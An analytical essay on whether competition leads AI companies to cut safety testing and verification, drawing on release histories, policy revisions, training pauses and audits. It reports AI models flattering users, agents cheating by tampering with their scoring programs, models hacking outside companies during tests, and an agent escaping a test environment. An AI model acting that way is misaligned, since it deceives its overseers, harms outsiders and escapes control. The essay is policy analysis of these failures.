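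Some recent training methods seem to need little compute. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, in realistic situations improved its model's behavior more broadly. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a small open model with 100 training steps and 51,200 answers in total, which is very little by the standards of a leading company. They got much weaker results on other models, perhaps because those models needed better training data or had less room to improve. These experiments also measure a model's behavior in tests, so they suggest that training a model to behave well in tests takes little compute, but they don't show what it would take to verify that the behavior will last.

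Money spent on alignment doesn't necessarily delay a release. A company could assign 200 people to alignment for a year while others train the model, and still release on the same day. It can write its values down early and reuse most of them for the next model. But testers can't finish checking a model until it exists, so final verification comes just before release. Brooks found that schedules squeeze testing at that stage. If competition leads companies to neglect part of alignment, they will most likely neglect verification.

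### The weakest premise

The weakest premise is now that specifying values takes a long time, at least if specifying means stating them. Companies can state their values in a public document and revise it between models, though hard cases remain. The argument still works if we replace its first premise with the claim that instilling and verifying values takes a long time, which the recent studies make plausible. But those studies don't support a delay of 50%, because none of them measured how long the work would take.

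The other premises hold better for verification than for alignment as a whole. Customers notice when a chatbot ignores their instructions, but they can't see whether a model would behave the same way with nobody checking, so they are unlikely to pay for the difference. Rivals also seem close. Apollo's assessments of GPT-6 Astra and Google's competing Gemini 4 Argon are dated only 40 days apart, a rough sign that leading companies can't count on a year's lead. If proper verification took three more weeks, a company might do it and stay ahead, but if it took a year, the company would have to accept falling behind or persuade its rivals to wait too.

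## How AI companies have treated safety testing under competition

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that eight people told the Financial Times the company had recently given testers just days to assess new models. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors such as Google, Meta and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called this reckless.

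The tests may also have become less demanding. OpenAI had committed to training some models further on subjects such as biological weapons to see how dangerous a determined user could make those models. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, it had done this only with older, weaker models. Testers also worked on unfinished versions that OpenAI continued to change, which a former employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that those versions were almost identical to the finished models and that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

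All of this comes from one newspaper report based largely on anonymous sources. Other outlets repeated it without confirming it. But eight people is a lot of sources for a story of this kind, and OpenAI defended its testing without disputing how long it took, so testing time very probably did fall. It is much less certain that the shorter tests missed dangers, because nobody named one that longer tests would have caught.

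A week is about 1/26 of six months. Automation could make up that difference for tests a computer can run by itself, such as putting thousands of dangerous questions to a model. It would help less with a trial of whether beginners do better laboratory work with a model's advice, because people still have to do the lab work.

The report also doesn't support the claim that first versions lose the most safety work. GPT-4, the first model of its generation, had six months of testing, while o3, which followed the similar o1, had only days. NASA also checked the Shuttle most carefully before its first flight. But OpenAI's rivals were further behind in 2022, so we can't separate the effect of stronger competition from that of growing familiarity.

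### An update that flattered users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model first released almost a year earlier. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later.

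OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released a model that was too flattering. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests before launch measured it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had good results, so OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision.

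OpenAI was admitting a mistake, so its account is good evidence of what it failed to test. The account is weaker evidence of why, since a company has little to gain from saying it was in a hurry. OpenAI did not mention a deadline. Another explanation, based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, is that OpenAI could count how many users liked the model but had no measure of flattery. It had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training, which probably made the problem worse.

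An extra week would have helped only if someone had used it to investigate the testers' doubts. OpenAI has since promised to treat such problems as reasons to stop a launch, as Microsoft does with security problems at its release gates.

### Late and missing safety reports

AI companies usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, with an important new model. In 2025 several of these reports were late. OpenAI released deep research, a tool that writes reports from online sources, about three weeks before its system card. Google took about three weeks to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had released as an experiment, and xAI took about six weeks for Grok 4. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier.

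Anyone can check these dates, so they are stronger evidence than the Financial Times report. But a company that publishes its test results late may still have finished testing on time. Until it publishes them, outsiders can't tell whether it did, even though people are already relying on the model.

### Models that companies use themselves

A new model's first users often work for the company that built it. On September 29, 2026, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models at this stage "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that companies had not put internal safeguards in place (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents but did not say which. Chan had just published a paper with senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the paper concerns a future risk, and these remarks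 were not among its findings.

The companies' own admissions are stronger evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during an internal test. OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off for that test. Anthropic said its Claude models hacked three companies during tests that ran without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

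A company may have reasons other than haste to turn off a safeguard. To measure how much damage a model could do, it has to remove the protections that make the model refuse, or it will measure those protections instead. That does not explain why nobody was watching the test closely enough to stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not monitored every run in which models used tools. It had concentrated on the runs it considered most dangerous, so the gap may have come from misjudging the risk or saving money on monitoring, rather than from a deadline.

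Internal use can also serve as a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees access to a model trained for long tasks, and they saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI stopped their access, then used what it had learned to design better tests. Cunningham defended this kind of early release, and it was reasonable here because few people were using the model and the company could withdraw it. But those conditions don't protect outsiders when a model can reach their computers.

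### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for dealing with catastrophic risks. The company committed to adopt stricter safeguards as its models became more capable, and to pause if it could not do so in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the commitment to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. A leading developer has therefore accepted a central premise of the argument from value specification, that a careful company can't count on its rivals to wait.

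Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blames slow government action and the need for safeguards that no company could provide alone. For example, researchers at RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable states was not currently possible. More time would solve that problem only if somebody used it to invent better security.

Anthropic had also found it hard to tell when a model had become dangerous enough to require a pause. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and they took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.

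The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
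| One competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind and their safety measures are weak | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's policy neither lists nor covers the last situation, in which Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger. The commitments it does make are also hard to enforce, because Anthropic itself has to judge how close its competitors are and how good their precautions are.

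It is debatable how much the revision changed in practice. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and that earlier versions of the policy already had an escape clause in case competitors did less. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they think it is better for the company to be honest about this than to keep a promise it would break. But they warn that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse.

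Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals. The goals are not binding, and the company grades its own progress. It acknowledges that work towards them "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", so it wants the announcement of the goals to put pressure on it to meet them.

An earlier revision shows that rules about testing can themselves create schedule pressure. The original policy required tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It also extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The longer interval may well have improved each test, but it also allowed more time to pass between tests.

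When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it had already said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, in the same revision, the company stopped assessing models before release for their ability to manipulate people. It planned to rely on its terms of use and on monitoring instead. This moved the safety work to after release, which is reasonable only if the company can notice manipulation and stop it before it does much harm.

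### Pauses in the middle of the race

Competition does not always make AI companies neglect safety. In August 2026, while rivals continued training, OpenAI paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its safeguards worked.

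OpenAI gave two reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It did not say in this account that it had withheld a release, but a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company said it would release the model eventually, and by November 17 it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the delay was, because the company never made the original date public.

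Anthropic at first insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave each a reason to avoid falling behind. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that within weeks Anthropic had paused some training too, after its models hacked other companies. Six months earlier, it had given up its commitment to pause, so a company's written policy may be a poor guide to what it will do, although Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should.

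These pauses are the best evidence that competition alone does not determine whether companies make time for safety work. OpenAI confirmed the main facts in a statement and said the work had been very costly and had delayed its research. Fortune (2026) cites outside estimates that the computing needed to investigate the break-in alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

But the pauses came after models had already broken into other companies' systems. NASA also stopped flying after it lost a Shuttle, which did not show that it had been careful before. A two-week pause is also short, about a third of the 40 days between Apollo Research's assessments of two competing models, so a leading company could stop for that long more easily than for a year. In September OpenAI paused training again after another of its agents escaped from a secure test environment, so the first round of improvements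 had not been enough.

We also hear about the pauses that happened but not the ones executives considered and rejected. To estimate how often companies put safety ahead of deadlines, we would need a list of every request their staff made for more time.

### Different results in the same race

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it appears to succeed without doing the job properly, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and repeated each version of a scenario five times. The table gives results for nine of the models, some from the tracker and others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

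| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these companies compete with each other, yet the worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Competition alone therefore does not predict which models will cheat.

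The results don't show how much deadlines matter, because nobody outside the companies knows how much time each model's developers had. The companies also differ in skill, training methods and spending. The rates for two Google models differ by a factor of nearly eight, so a model's age and type may matter more than the pressure on its developer. The delay in August may not explain Astra's low rate, because OpenAI also changed its training methods around that time, and Sol did nearly as well.

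The small differences between models may not be real. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate is just outside that interval, but rates close to Gemini 4 Neon's are well inside it. The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks in July, all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

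Customers notice cheating, at least when it spoils their work, so companies have a commercial reason to reduce it. A low cheating rate is therefore weak evidence that a company has done the safety work its customers can't see. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, although it also sells private tests to AI developers.

A better study would compare the same model before and after extra weeks of safety work, or compare models that one company made with more time to those it made with less. Companies could make the second comparison possible by publishing how many days testers had with each finished model.

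### Staff and spending

Following budgets would be the most direct way to test whether competition cuts safety work by a larger share than other work. If a company doubled its staff but kept the same number of safety researchers, their share would halve without anyone losing a job. No leading AI company appears to publish the figures needed for this comparison over several years. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, but it did not.

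In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It broke up the team less than a year later, and people familiar with the work told reporters that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote publicly as he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He knew the work well, but he was leaving after a disagreement with the company's leaders.

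OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it watches. If those models account for two fifths of the company's use of AI models, monitoring adds 0.4 × 20%, or 8%, to the total. That increase is large enough for a manager to notice but much smaller than the 50% delay that Yudkowsky predicted. However, monitoring is only part of alignment, and the 8% measures computing, not time.

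### Assessors inside the companies

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their work before a release. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own staff. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, including Apollo Research.

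These assessors have an advantage over the researchers who publish security flaws because they can examine a model while only the company's employees are using it.

Like security researchers, outside assessors can pressure a company by publishing their findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports, so it risks embarrassment if it ignores a problem. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but the company can remove confidential information and ask them to wait. The security researchers at Project Zero had better results when they set the publication date themselves than when they let companies choose. If OpenAI's requests often delayed reports until after a launch, those reports would put little pressure on the people deciding whether to launch.

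No assessor has the power to stop a release, which Frances Kelsey used to keep thalidomide off the American market. The testers who doubted GPT-4o also lacked that power. Assessors depend on the company for access too, and might hesitate to write something that could make them lose it. NASA tried to avoid this problem by funding its independent authority from headquarters rather than from the projects it judged.

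### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

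Like Project Zero's 90-day limit, these dates are deadlines for the safety work itself. But a company can hire an auditor on time and still give the auditor very little to examine, whereas a patch either fixes a flaw or doesn't. The order of the dates makes this more likely, because companies must choose their auditors before the standards are due. An auditor who starts in January might spend the first month without an agreed standard to apply.

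The companies will also choose who judges them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of this arrangement on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported falsely that pollution was within the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

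Better incentives may do less for AI audits than for pollution audits, because measuring smoke from a chimney is easier than judging whether an AI model will behave well when nobody is watching. The Gujarat regulator could also punish polluters, whereas the accord is voluntary. But the companies could copy the payment arrangement without a new law by paying into a common fund and letting somebody else assign the auditors.
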